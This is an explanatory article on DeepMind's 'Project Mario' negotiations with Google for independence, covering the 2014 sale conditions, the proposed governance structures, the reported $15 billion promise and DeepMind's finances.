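# Project Mario and the reported $15 billion promise to fund an independent DeepMind

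## What was Project Mario, and how did it end?

Project Mario was DeepMind's code name for its talks with Google about becoming independent. Google had bought the London artificial intelligence lab in 2014. From 2015 to 2021, DeepMind's founders sought a legal structure that would prevent Google's shareholders from having sole control of the most powerful AI the lab might one day build. According to two books, Google signed a term sheet (a summary of intended terms, usually not legally binding) that promised the new organization $15 billion over ten years. DeepMind never separated from Google, and in late April 2021 it told its staff that the talks were over.

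Much of the story comes from anonymous sources, and the journalists who spoke to them disagree on some points. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is the source for the name Project Mario and for most of the dated events between late 2016 and 2018. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) has more on what DeepMind's employees heard and when, and gives a different code name, "watermelon".

### The sale and its conditions

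Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg was a New Zealand researcher he had met at University College London, and Suleyman had been a friend since his schooldays. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Hassabis ran the lab until August 2026, when he became the lab's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

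Google first approached DeepMind about a purchase in late 2013. Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, flew to London, where the founders showed him a program that had taught itself to play the Atari game Breakout. Accounts differ on whether they needed a buyer. Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an investigation for The Economist's 1843 magazine, wrote that the lab had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games. Jeffrey Dastin, in *Google's top AI executive seeks the profound over profits and the "prosaic"* (2025), reported for Reuters that the founders reasoned Google's money would help the lab survive and give them time for science.

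Google has never disclosed the price it paid for DeepMind. Three people told Dastin that it was around $650 million, which is also Olson's figure. Hodson gives $600 million, and Wikipedia's entry *Google DeepMind* lists press estimates from $400 million to $650 million. Olson reports that Facebook offered $150 million more than Google, and that the founders turned it down because Facebook would not accept an ethics board. If her figures are right, they gave up nearly a fifth of Facebook's offer to get one, which makes it unlikely that the safeguards were just for show.

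The first condition was that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, whether in weapons, in autonomous drones or in support of soldiers in the field. The second was that Google's leaders would sign an agreement placing any AGI that DeepMind built under the oversight of an ethics board. Nobody had yet decided who would sit on the board, but Hassabis and Suleyman intended to choose the members themselves and give them full authority. According to Olson, Page understood that such a board would make AGI harder to profit from but accepted it.

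Hodson was the first to report on the contract behind the second condition, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Senior London barristers drafted it, and the two companies signed it the year before the sale. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might be developed, and barred Google from unilaterally taking over the lab's intellectual property. One person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another source said that all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

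This is difficult to reconcile with Olson's version, in which Google abandoned the ethics board in 2015, four years before Hodson described it as a working safeguard. Perhaps there were two bodies, a contractual panel that included the founders and a wider board with outside members, and Google abandoned only the second. Or Hodson's sources may have been describing what the contract provided for, not what existed. Either way, the founders do not seem to have thought the agreement was enough, since they spent the next several years asking for something stronger.

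### The meeting at SpaceX

The board with outside members held its first meeting at the California headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Olson puts it about a year after the sale, while Mallaby's date is August 2015, some nineteen months after. Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. Besides him and the three founders, Olson's source remembered these people in the room:

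- Page, together with Sundar Pichai, who was about to take over as Google's chief executive, and Kent Walker, the head of Google's legal department
- Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn
- Peter Dayan, a neuroscientist who had supervised Hassabis's postdoctoral work
- Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher

Mallaby considers the meeting a failure. Olson writes that it went smoothly, but that Google later told the founders it no longer wanted an ethics board. Google said that some members had conflicts of interest, including Musk, who was planning to support AI projects outside DeepMind, and that setting up the board would be legally impossible. Some of the people appointed to the board thought this absurd and suspected that Google did not want to give up a lucrative technology. Suleyman, who had pushed hardest for the board, was furious.

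The suspicion may have been right, but the complaint about Musk had substance. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk to say that somebody ought to build AGI before Google did. A month later he proposed a laboratory to do this, and Musk agreed to all of it. If Mallaby's date for the DeepMind oversight board's first meeting is correct, Musk attended it about two months after agreeing to back a competitor. The competitor, OpenAI, launched in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion from a group that included Musk and Hoffman, so two of the board's outside members were funding a rival within months of that meeting. Whatever Google's real motive was, it could hardly have kept the board as it stood, but it could have chosen other members and did not.

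### An Alphabet company, and then something more

Hassabis and Suleyman took their grievance to Google's leadership and received a different offer. Google was preparing to reorganise under a holding company, Alphabet, whose other businesses would be separate from Google. Each would have its own budget, accounts and board, and could take outside investors. DeepMind could become one of these "bets", as Alphabet calls them. This appealed to the founders. Legg later told Olson that they had wanted to keep some control and have enough independence to act if very powerful AGI seemed near.

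Olson thinks the founders misread the company. She attributes the reorganisation more to a stagnant share price, since moving loss-making ventures out of Google would make the advertising business look better to Wall Street. She also writes that the founders spent eighteen months discussing with Page and other executives what an "autonomous" unit would be, then gained nothing when Google announced Alphabet. But Google announced Alphabet in August 2015, the same month in which Mallaby places the SpaceX meeting, so eighteen months of talks cannot fit between the two. The talks probably continued through 2016. Verily, a life sciences unit, and the self-driving car project, under the name Waymo, became separate Alphabet companies, but DeepMind did not.

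According to Dastin's sources, Alphabet executives, including finance chief Ruth Porat, opposed making DeepMind a standalone unit. They argued that AI was too strategic to let go, and that DeepMind's only customer was Google, whereas Waymo could expect a wide range of customers. Spinning DeepMind out as a separate company was out of the question.

Page, now Alphabet's chief executive and the closest Hassabis had to a boss, was more encouraging. Hodson reports that Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and that early in his career Page had said he built Google solely to found an AI company. In 2016 he backed the founders' wish for independence, and Olson describes him as showering them with promises. The founders believed him and hired bankers to plan the separation and two London law firms to design the new organisation. They also consulted a leading British commercial lawyer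 who had worked on deals for Shell, Vodafone and the mining company BHP Billiton. By now they wanted more than a place among Alphabet's other companies. They planned a "global interest company", a public-interest body of a kind that did not yet exist in law, which would license its inventions to Google and spend most of its effort on problems such as disease and climate change.

The founders' stated reason for seeking independence hardly changed. They believed that AGI might be the most powerful technology ever made, and that one corporation should not control it. Google owed its shareholders growing profits, and if DeepMind succeeded, Google would almost certainly want to sell and control the result. OpenAI's arrival strengthened the founders' argument, because OpenAI had the same goal but promised to work for humanity, which made DeepMind look like an advertising company's lab.

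Another reason, according to people who know Hassabis and spoke to Dastin, is that he regards himself as the scientist best placed to develop AGI safely. Other AI leaders think the same of themselves. Musk distrusted Hassabis's ambitions, and wrote in a 2016 email to OpenAI's leaders that DeepMind wanted "one mind to rule the world". Around 2019, at a dinner in Silicon Valley, an OpenAI executive proposed that if either lab came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should work together, so that neither cut corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to continue alone. He was evidently more concerned about Google having concentrated control of AGI than about DeepMind having it.

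### Google changes its mind

Page's support did not last. He and his co-founder Sergey Brin had stepped back from running Google in 2015 to pursue other interests, and the decision gradually passed to people who had to make the business work. Mallaby reports that Pichai and David Drummond, Alphabet's chief legal officer, reversed the company's position in November 2016. More meetings followed in January 2017. Pichai proposed splitting DeepMind, which would have left at least part of the lab with Google, but the founders wanted to take all of it out.

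According to Mallaby, Pichai reasoned that AI had become central to Google's search and cloud computing businesses. Google Brain, the company's other AI research group, had already improved the targeting of the advertisements that brought in more than 90 percent of Google's revenue. Olson adds that Pichai, unlike Page, didn't have the time to help one of Google's most valuable units leave, and probably didn't have much desire to either.

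DeepMind's success made matters worse for the founders. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion at the board game Go, by four games to one, and more than 200 million people watched. Google then wanted a second match in China, a market it had left in 2010 and hoped to re-enter. Hassabis was uneasy but agreed to a contest with the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen in May 2017. AlphaGo won all three games, and the Chinese authorities blocked nearly all broadcasts. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said on stage that China's big internet companies should try TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software. The event illustrated Pichai's point. Google was using DeepMind's most famous program to court cloud customers while DeepMind was planning its exit.

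### Scotland

The founders were confident enough to tell the staff anyway. They rented a hotel and conference complex in a remote part of Scotland, where Hassabis and Suleyman announced that DeepMind would leave Google's control and become a global interest company, which they compared to the United Nations and the Gates Foundation. They said Google would keep a stake and the separation would be complete by September 2017, only a few months away.

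Olson dates the meeting to May 2017 and says that the whole staff, more than 300 people, attended. Mallaby gives June 2017 and about 500 people. Three people also confirmed to Dastin that the leaders announced a break from Google at a Scottish retreat that year, so the event is well supported. Mallaby is probably right about the date, since Olson also places the meeting a few weeks after the Wuzhen match, which ended on May 27. I would not rely on either headcount.

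Employees loved the plan, which would let them work on the world's largest problems while keeping a technology company's salaries. But they had to keep quiet about it, even among themselves. Managers sometimes asked them to use the code name or to write only through encrypted apps such as Signal, and some advised against discussing the plan on Google's services, including Gmail. Many researchers assumed that the secrecy had to do with keeping dangerous technology from being misused. Their worry about misuse grew when they learned of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to apply AI to uses such as recognising objects in drone video. Google had joined the programme and withdrew only after large protests by its own workers.

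Google returned the founders' proposal heavily marked up, according to Mallaby. September 2017 passed without a separation. Hassabis and other managers told employees that it was six months off, and six months later they said so again. DeepMind's engineers began to doubt that it would ever happen.

Some of their doubts were about the plan itself. Suleyman wanted the new rules between DeepMind and Google to be legally binding, but neither he nor the other leaders could explain how that would work. Nobody had a clear answer, for example, on whether DeepMind could take Google to court if Google later decided to use its AI for military purposes. Staff had to draft guidelines forbidding the use of their AI for human rights abuses or for "bad purposes" in general, but nobody could define a bad purpose. DeepMind's leaders had also said in 2017 that the ethics team would grow to 25 people within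 a year, but it reached only 15. One former manager blamed the leadership's preoccupation with leaving Google.

This leads Olson to question whether the founders wanted to prevent misuse or mainly to keep control for themselves. These motives are less opposed than she suggests, because someone who believes a technology is dangerous and trusts his own judgement will want to control it to prevent misuse. Her narrower criticism is more convincing, that the founders had thought much harder about who should control AGI than about which uses to forbid.

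### The agreement of 2018 and the end of the talks

In early 2018, by Mallaby's account, the two sides did reach an agreement. It unravelled in April.

The founders still had some leverage. Many researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, as Hodson observed in 2019, and Google would rather have them at a semi-independent DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. As a fallback, the founders had also prepared to walk out with money pledged by outside backers. But Google controlled the lab through its ownership and funding, and that November it exercised that control. On November 8 it announced a new division, Google Health. Five days later, news broke that DeepMind Health, which Suleyman had built to supply software to British hospitals, would become part of it. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's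 accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent and that the change did not let Google use the data for other products. The move still angered many of the unit's employees.

Suleyman went on leave from DeepMind in August 2019 and moved to a job at Google a few months later.

DeepMind was also becoming more expensive. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million. By 2019 its yearly loss had reached £477 million, or about $660 million. These sums were small for Alphabet, but the more it spent on DeepMind, the stronger its claim to a return became.

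Olson reported the outcome in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021, and The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) summarizes the report. The founders had suggested the legal structure of a nonprofit, arguing that powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". Google answered that this made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind. This doesn't explain the timing well, because Google could have said the same in 2018, when it came close to a deal. But it fits well enough with what Pichai and Porat had argued from the start, that DeepMind was too useful to give away. After seven years of funding DeepMind, Google had even less reason to give it up.

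A review board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work from then on. In a public statement that did not mention defeat, DeepMind said it had over the years "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group", and that it still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support.

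## What would a "global interest company" have been, and who would have controlled it?

To set up a global interest company, the founders would have had to adapt an existing legal form or persuade Parliament to create a new one. Published accounts describe three designs. In the first, DeepMind would have become an Alphabet company with a nine-seat board, and Alphabet would have filled only three of the seats. The founders then proposed to leave Alphabet and turn the lab into a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shares or shareholders. The last design would have split the lab, with its applied work moving into Google and its AGI research becoming the global interest company, which would have licensed its technology to Google.

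The designs differ most in what Alphabet would have owned. If DeepMind had become an Alphabet company, Alphabet would have owned all of it, or most of it if outsiders had invested. If DeepMind had become a company limited by guarantee, Alphabet would have owned none of it. Under the split, Alphabet would have owned the applied work outright and had a contract for the rest.

### Nine seats and six trustees

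According to Olson, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman would have held DeepMind's three seats on the board, and Page, Brin and Pichai would have held Alphabet's. Three independent commercial directors, whom she doesn't name, would have filled the rest. This "3-3-3" board would have overseen the company's daily business and decided by majority vote. Olson describes it as part of the plan for the separated organisation, not the Alphabet company proposed earlier. But she also describes Pichai as Google's head of products at the time, a job he left in 2015, so the plan for the board may be older than the plan for the separated organisation.

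With nine members, a majority would have been five votes. DeepMind and Alphabet would have had three each, so in a dispute between them, either side would have needed at least two of the three independents to win. The two companies could have outvoted the independents six to three if they agreed. But on the questions that worried the founders most, such as whether to sell a dangerous system, two independents would have had the decisive votes. There could be no tie if all nine members voted, but a single empty independent seat would have made a four-four tie possible.

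This assumes that each side voted as a bloc, which was far from certain. Page sympathised with the founders, and with his vote they would have needed only one independent. Of the eight ways the three independents could have voted, four would have given the founders a majority without Page, and seven with him. Alphabet would have gained just as much if one of the founders had defected, and Hassabis and Suleyman did not always agree.

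Olson doesn't report who would have chosen the independent directors, which matters more than how many seats each side had. It is also unclear who could have dismissed them. In an ordinary company, the shareholders can usually replace the directors. If Alphabet had owned DeepMind's shares, it could have replaced directors who outvoted it, unless the company's articles (its internal rules) prevented this. That would have been a good reason for the founders to want a company with no shareholders.

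Olson describes a second body, a council of six trustees with no ties to either side, who would have made sure that DeepMind kept to its social and ethical mission. DeepMind would have published their names and decisions. By contrast, outsiders didn't know who sat on the earlier Ethics Board, set up under the contract that preceded the sale, according to 9to5Google's summary of Hodson's article. The founders wanted trustees of the highest standing and approached Barack Obama, along with a former US vice president and a former CIA director. A well-informed source told Olson that several of those approached agreed, but Olson doesn't say which ones. Their agreement is weak evidence that the plan was near completion, because agreeing to join the board of an organisation that doesn't yet exist involves little commitment.

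Olson says the trustees would have had a duty to protect the mission, but doesn't say whether they could have overruled the operating board or dismissed a director. If they could do neither, they could only have objected in public. An objection from a former president would have embarrassed Google, but Google could have ignored it.

### A company without shareholders

A company limited by guarantee registers with Companies House, files accounts and has directors, much like any other private company. It has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a fixed sum, typically £1, towards its debts if it closes. According to Company Law Club's *What is a company limited by guarantee*, the members have ultimate control because they can usually appoint and remove the directors, but they have no stake they can sell. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, the first members are whoever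 signs the document that forms the company.

The most important question about a DeepMind limited by guarantee is who its members would have been, and the published accounts leave it open. If the three founders had been the only members, they could have dismissed any director they disliked, including the independent ones. If the six trustees had been the members, they would have had power over the operating board, which they lack in Olson's description. Alphabet could also have been a member, perhaps without a vote, since a guarantee company can have different classes of member. DeepMind could have kept the 3-3-3 board, including Alphabet's three seats, after becoming a company limited by guarantee, because the articles can let an outside backer appoint some of the directors.

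The members would also have been the main people able to hold the company to its purposes, by replacing directors who strayed from them. A company limited by guarantee doesn't give the public that power. It isn't necessarily a nonprofit either, because the law allows it to distribute profits, and most guarantee companies that don't do so are barred by their own articles. DeepMind would have needed a further legal status, such as that of a charity or a community interest company, to get an outside enforcer. The Charity Commission has regulatory powers over charities in England and Wales. Another regulator vets community interest companies, which are businesses that must serve the community and have an "asset lock" that keeps their assets and profits for community benefit.

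Olson's version of the plan doesn't fit a company limited by guarantee. She writes that the founders decided against a plain nonprofit, the route OpenAI had taken, and wanted a completely new legal form. But she also writes that at the Scottish retreat they told staff DeepMind would be a nonprofit partly owned by Google. Nobody can own part of a company limited by guarantee, because since 1980 the law in Great Britain has barred anyone from forming one with share capital. Giving Google's stake another name would not have helped, since the Act's provisions on *Types of company* treat any clause that divides the business into "shares or interests" as share capital. Under *A company's constitution*, the Act also voids any non-member's right to a share of the profits. Google could have joined as a member and taken a share of the profits if the articles allowed it, and a person describing the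 plan to 300 employees might loosely have called that part-ownership.

The founders could have solved the problem in other ways. Their name for the new body resembles "community interest company", a type of company that can have shares. Google could have owned some of the shares, while the asset lock would have stopped it from taking most of the value. Or a company limited by guarantee could have held a controlling stake in an ordinary company, with Google as the minority shareholder. Neither arrangement appears in the published accounts.

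The accounts most likely describe different proposals. Ajay Pal Singh's summary of Olson's 2021 report, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), mentions a partial spin-out and a move to a legal structure used by nonprofits as separate options. Google would have kept some of the shares in a partial spin-out, but a guarantee company has no shares. Olson's book seems to treat the two as one plan, or perhaps the founders did when they spoke to the staff. The accounts are compatible if they describe stages in a negotiation, but they can't all describe the same company.

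### What Google would have received

Without shares, Google would have relied on a contract for its claim on DeepMind's work. In Olson's account, DeepMind would have given Alphabet an exclusive licence to use its AI advances to improve Google's search services, so DeepMind could not have sold the same rights to anyone else, such as Microsoft for its rival search engine.

Google and DeepMind already had a smaller arrangement of this kind. A team of about twenty researchers, called DeepMind for Google, worked to improve YouTube's recommendations and Google's ad targeting. A source familiar with the contracts told Olson that Google had agreed to give DeepMind half of the money from these improvements. Suleyman had also set up a division called Applied, which looked for uses of DeepMind's methods in health care, energy and robotics. Hundreds of other researchers were free to work on AGI.

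The split would have left each side needing the other, even though the applied teams were small and already separate. Those teams applied the kind of methods that the research side developed, so once Google took them over, it would have depended on the licence for new methods. The AGI researchers would have lost the part of the lab that earned money. That dependence might have made the arrangement stable, or it might have led to constant arguments about which inventions the licence covered.

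The largest of those arguments would have been over AGI. Olson doesn't say whether the licence included it. If it did, Google would have had first use of the technology the founders wanted to keep from being controlled by any single company. Limiting the licence to search would have offered less protection than it seems to, because a search engine that ran on AGI could do almost any intellectual work a user asked for. If the licence excluded AGI, Google would have spent years funding technology it might never be allowed to use.

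### Could anyone have enforced limits on use?

While Alphabet owned DeepMind, the lab probably could not have sued Google for putting its AI to military use, because an owner can replace directors who take it to court. An independent DeepMind that owned its technology could have written a ban into Google's licence, with a right to cancel if Google broke it, and sued for breach of contract. This is ordinary commercial law, which the founders' lawyers could have explained to them. The founders still had no clear answer for their staff, which suggests either that they had not yet settled this part of the deal with Google or that Google was resisting it.

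A court can enforce a ban only if a judge can tell what it covers. Hassabis has described the condition attached to the 2014 sale as a promise that no DeepMind technology "will be used for military or intelligence purposes". This plainly rules out a program that steers an armed drone. It is less clear whether it rules out a method that makes Google's data centres cheaper to run, if an army rents space in them. "Bad purposes", the phrase that DeepMind's staff had to work with, is much vaguer. But Singh mentions more specific rules that the lab had drafted to keep its AI out of autonomous weapons and surveillance.

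A later attempt suggests that drafting the terms was manageable. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight mechanisms for Google's dealings with the Pentagon. Turner recalls in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that experts in military and surveillance law praised the document. It included a review body, which he wanted Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, to lead, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Hassabis referred the proposal to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an answer, and Google signed a Pentagon contract a few weeks later. Turner is not a neutral witness, because he was campaigning against the deal. Still, if one researcher could write terms that specialists respected, DeepMind's founders could have done so in 2017 with lawyers on hand, though getting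 Google to accept them was harder.

DeepMind would also have needed a way to find out what Google was doing. Most breaches would have happened inside Google's own systems or under confidential government contracts, so the licence would have had to let DeepMind or an independent auditor inspect both. The lab had few people for such work. Olson reports that by 2020 fewer than a dozen of its nearly one thousand employees worked on ethics, and only two people with doctorates were doing academic research on the subject.

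### Google's money without Google's control

Some employees wondered whether the founders were being naive, since they seemed to think Google would keep paying for AGI while they kept the right to control it. The criticism has some force. Google owned all of DeepMind and was covering its losses. Under the founders' proposals, it would have kept funding the lab in return for three of nine votes, or for a licence, and given up the ability to overrule the people it was paying.

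In the founders' defence, Google would have got a good deal for its money. It would have had exclusive use of DeepMind's work in its most important business, had seats on the board, and kept researchers who might otherwise have left. Governments and foundations often pay for research that they don't direct. The founders also thought that no owner should be able to block a decision to stop work on AI. Hassabis planned that when DeepMind came close to AGI, it would stop improving its models and invite the world's best scientists and mathematicians, such as Terence Tao of the University of California, to examine them and work out how to control them. Suleyman thought this relied too much on theory and that AI would be safe only if people governed it. Either approach requires somebody with the authority to stop work, and a company whose shareholders are waiting for a return has a strong reason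 to continue.

This defence is convincing for the technology that DeepMind already had. It is weaker for AGI, because Google would have been financing the most valuable thing the lab could produce while other people decided whether Google could have it. A listed company would struggle to justify those terms to its shareholders, though a foundation might accept them. The founders would not have escaped Google's influence entirely, either. A company limited by guarantee can borrow money but has no shares to sell, and DeepMind was far from covering its own costs. Google would still have paid most of its bills, even if DeepMind had taken it to court over a military contract, so DeepMind's independence depended on how firmly Google had committed to keep paying.

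## How much money did Google promise, and how good is the evidence?

Both books put the promise at $15 billion. Olson describes it as a ten-year grant that DeepMind could spend while operating independently, and Mallaby writes that the money was for AGI research. Nobody has published the document, and neither Google nor DeepMind is known to have confirmed the sum.

The $15 billion Google reportedly promised to help DeepMind leave was about 23 times the roughly $650 million it had paid for the whole lab in 2014, and 15 times the pledges that launched OpenAI in 2015. The evidence for the sum is fairly good, but the evidence for when Google made the promise and on what terms is much weaker.

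### Two books and at least two documents

Olson relies on one person familiar with the agreement. She adds that Hassabis told colleagues more than once that Pichai himself had signed the term sheet, which made Google look serious this time. This is some support, but it is second-hand, and Hassabis had a reason to make the promise sound solid because he needed his researchers to stay while the talks dragged on.

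Olson's 2021 Wall Street Journal report isn't an independent source, since she wrote both, and it may not have included the figure. The Verge's summary, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, covers Google's reason for refusing and DeepMind's latest loss but mentions no promised sum. A $15 billion promise would have been the most striking fact in the story, so Olson probably learned of it, or became confident enough to print it, after May 2021.

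Mallaby's book is better corroboration. He spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours and interviewed other people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. He probably didn't take the number from Olson's earlier book, because he dates the promise differently. Both writers may still have spoken to the same person. If Mallaby got the figure from Hassabis, it is more credible, because Hassabis was still running Google's AI lab and had little to gain from reminding his employer of a promise it hadn't kept.

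The disagreement over dates is harder to resolve. Olson says Google signed before the mid-2017 staff meeting in Scotland. Mallaby puts the $15 billion in an early 2018 agreement that soon fell apart, and also describes an earlier term sheet from the summer of 2016.

The order of events in Olson's book counts against her term sheet being the one from 2016. She writes that Google first withdrew its offer to make DeepMind an Alphabet company, then proposed a partial separation as a compromise and put its commitment in writing. If the withdrawal was the change of mind that Mallaby dates to November 2016, Google signed her term sheet in the following seven months, which fits neither of his dates.

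Long negotiations tend to produce several drafts, so the likeliest explanation is that there were at least two documents, and that Olson's source remembered the sum from one and the date of another. Early 2018 is a more plausible date for the $15 billion, because DeepMind was growing fast and the sum would have been even further out of proportion to its costs in 2016. But the founders' confidence in Scotland is easier to understand if they already had a signed promise, although the 2016 term sheet could explain it even if it promised less. Google probably did put $15 billion in writing at some point, but it is much less certain that the founders had that promise when they told their staff DeepMind was leaving.

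### What Google's signature was worth

A term sheet is usually just a basis for further talks, as Olson notes, and until both sides sign full contracts, either can normally walk away without owing the other anything. Any binding terms tend to cover side matters, such as confidentiality or a period in which neither party may negotiate with anyone else. A court would look at the wording and not just the title, so a "term sheet" can be a contract if its signers clearly meant it to be one. But neither book describes the founders trying to enforce theirs.

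Pichai's signature was therefore more a moral commitment than a legal one. At the time he ran only Google, not its parent company, Alphabet, and a commitment of this size would normally go to Alphabet's board.

The terms that would have determined how independent the money made DeepMind remain unreported, including whether Google attached conditions. Google might have been able to stop paying if DeepMind missed its research goals, if Hassabis left, or if the lab worked with a competitor. More conditions would have left Google with more of the control the founders were trying to escape.

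The timing of the payments matters too. Equal instalments over ten years would have been $1.5 billion a year. But Google could also have started with about $750 million, roughly what DeepMind spent in 2018, and raised the payment by 15 percent a year, for a similar total and a final payment of around $2.6 billion. That would have suited a growing lab, but it would have left more than two-thirds of the money for the second five years, giving Google longer to change its mind before paying most of it.

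It is also unclear how much of the $15 billion would have been cash. DeepMind needed computing power as well as salaries, and Google could have provided some of the sum as time in its own data centres. That time would have cost Google less than the stated price, and DeepMind could not have spent it elsewhere. It is not known whether the sum included the half share of gains that Google had already agreed to pay for improvements to its products.

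If Google had stopped paying in, say, the fourth year, a full contract might have let DeepMind cancel Google's licence or demand the remaining money at once. Without such a remedy, Google could have undermined DeepMind's independence by threatening to withhold the next payment whenever the two disagreed.

### The promise and DeepMind's bills

DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017 and spent £200 million on staff, which were $364 million and $258 million at that year's average exchange rate of about $1.29 to the pound. An annual payment of $1.5 billion would have covered the loss four times over, or the staff costs almost six times.

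Total spending is a better comparison, since it doesn't depend on what Alphabet chose to pay for DeepMind's services. DeepMind's 2017 loss plus the £54 million it billed its sister companies gives costs of roughly £336 million for that year. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid* has figures for 2018 and 2019, and DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 covers 2023 and 2024. The table converts each year's expenses at that year's approximate average exchange rate.

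| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Dollars per pound | Expenses in dollars | Share of $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | about £336 million | 1.29 | $433 million | 29% |
| 2018 | £103 million | £568 million | 1.33 | $755 million | 50% |
| 2019 | £266 million | £717 million | 1.28 | $918 million | 61% |
| 2023 | £1,527 million | £1,391 million | 1.24 | $1,725 million | 115% |
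| 2024 | £1,325 million | £1,114 million | 1.28 | $1,426 million | 95% |

DeepMind's revenue from 2020 to 2024 came to more than $7.8 billion. Subtracting 2023 and 2024 leaves about $4.2 billion for the three missing years, 2020 to 2022, or an average of $1.4 billion a year. The promised $1.5 billion a year would have been a huge increase for DeepMind in 2017, but it was close to the company's ordinary budget by the early 2020s.

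Nearly all of this was Alphabet's money. DeepMind had no significant outside customers, and its revenue was what other Alphabet companies paid it for research. In 2018 and 2019 those payments fell far short of its costs, and Alphabet had to cover the difference. Over the next three years, DeepMind's average annual revenue was roughly four times the 2019 figure, still from Alphabet. The increase probably had more to do with how Alphabet chose to pay for research than with commercial success.

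If the reported $15 billion had been paid in equal instalments over ten years starting in 2018, DeepMind would have received $10.5 billion by the end of 2024. In those seven years, Alphabet covered about $1.7 billion of DeepMind's expenses for 2018 and 2019 and then paid it $7.8 billion in fees, for a total of about $9.5 billion. If the fees stayed at their 2024 level through 2027, the ten-year total would be about $14.6 billion.

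Alphabet was on course to spend almost exactly what it had reportedly promised, and it also kept the lab. The two amounts are less close than they look, because part of the fees came back to Alphabet as profit, but the amount of money can hardly have made the deal unacceptable. When Google complained in 2021 about how much it had already spent, it was really arguing about what the money should buy.

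The founders might also have regretted fixing the sum. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* reports that OpenAI was projecting losses of $14 billion for 2026 alone, so a grant meant to last DeepMind a decade would have covered about one year of OpenAI's losses. To keep up, an independent DeepMind would have had to ask for more money long before 2027, most obviously from Google.

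### What the accounts leave out

These comparisons rest on the accounts of DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company that is only part of Google DeepMind. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, but the British company said the change "had no impact on the operations of the company". The merged lab's costs are almost certainly much higher than those in the British accounts.

Even within the British company, the figures depend heavily on how Alphabet divides its costs. Other Alphabet companies employ the researchers and charge DeepMind for them. From 2023 to 2024, staff and related costs rose from £826 million to £1,012 million, yet total expenses fell by £277 million, so all other costs must have dropped from about £564 million to £102 million. DeepMind attributes the fall in total expenses to lower charges from the rest of the group. A leading AI lab probably could not have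 bought its computing power and everything else except staff for £102 million in 2024, so most of the computing bill was probably elsewhere in Alphabet's books.

DeepMind's recent profits are weak evidence of whether it could have supported itself, because Alphabet decides how profitable it is. DeepMind made a profit of £113 million in 2023 and £174 million in 2024 by charging its sister companies its costs plus an agreed margin. In 2023 it also paid a £175 million dividend on its only share, which returned some of Alphabet's money to Alphabet.

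The accounts also show a capital contribution of £1.115 billion, which is money an owner puts into a company without receiving new shares. It helped offset losses from earlier years. The accounts don't show the payments in more detail because British rules allow a wholly owned company like DeepMind to leave out its cash flow statement and most of its dealings with the rest of the group.

DeepMind has a letter from Google rather than a ten-year promise. The letter assures DeepMind's directors that Google will provide enough support for the company to pay its debts for at least twelve months after they approve the accounts. Such letters are routine for subsidiaries, but the founders wanted longer-term security. Hodson reports that Alphabet had already paused Google Fiber, its internet service business, once it became clear that a return would take decades. AI researchers wondered privately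 whether Porat, the finance chief, would do the same to DeepMind. A binding ten-year commitment would have settled that question, but the letter leaves it open every year.

### Money from other people

The founders wanted $5 billion in outside pledges to fund their plan to leave Google if the talks failed, according to Mallaby. Hoffman, who had sat on the short-lived oversight board, pledged $1 billion. Joe Tsai, a co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, turned them down. Meanwhile, lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to release the lab, according to Axios, which interviewed Mallaby about the book.

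If the new lab had started in January 2018 and spent as much as DeepMind did, Hoffman's $1 billion would have run out in the spring of 2019. The full $5 billion would have lasted until sometime in 2022. Costs might have been higher, because a lab outside Google would have had to buy computing power at market prices.

Pledges are also not always paid in full. Olson reports that Musk promised OpenAI $1 billion over several years but gave only $50 million to $100 million before he left. Hoffman may well have been more dependable, but the founders would have been giving up a company that was already paying their bills for money that others had only promised.

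Google owned DeepMind, so the founders could have left with only the people willing to follow them. They also had their own money at stake. Hodson wrote in 2019 that they were approaching the end of their earn-out, the period they had to stay to collect everything due to them from the sale, and that Hassabis's shares were probably worth around £100 million. One source said Alphabet had delayed that date by two years. The walk-away plan was probably most useful as a threat, and it became less convincing the longer the founders stayed.

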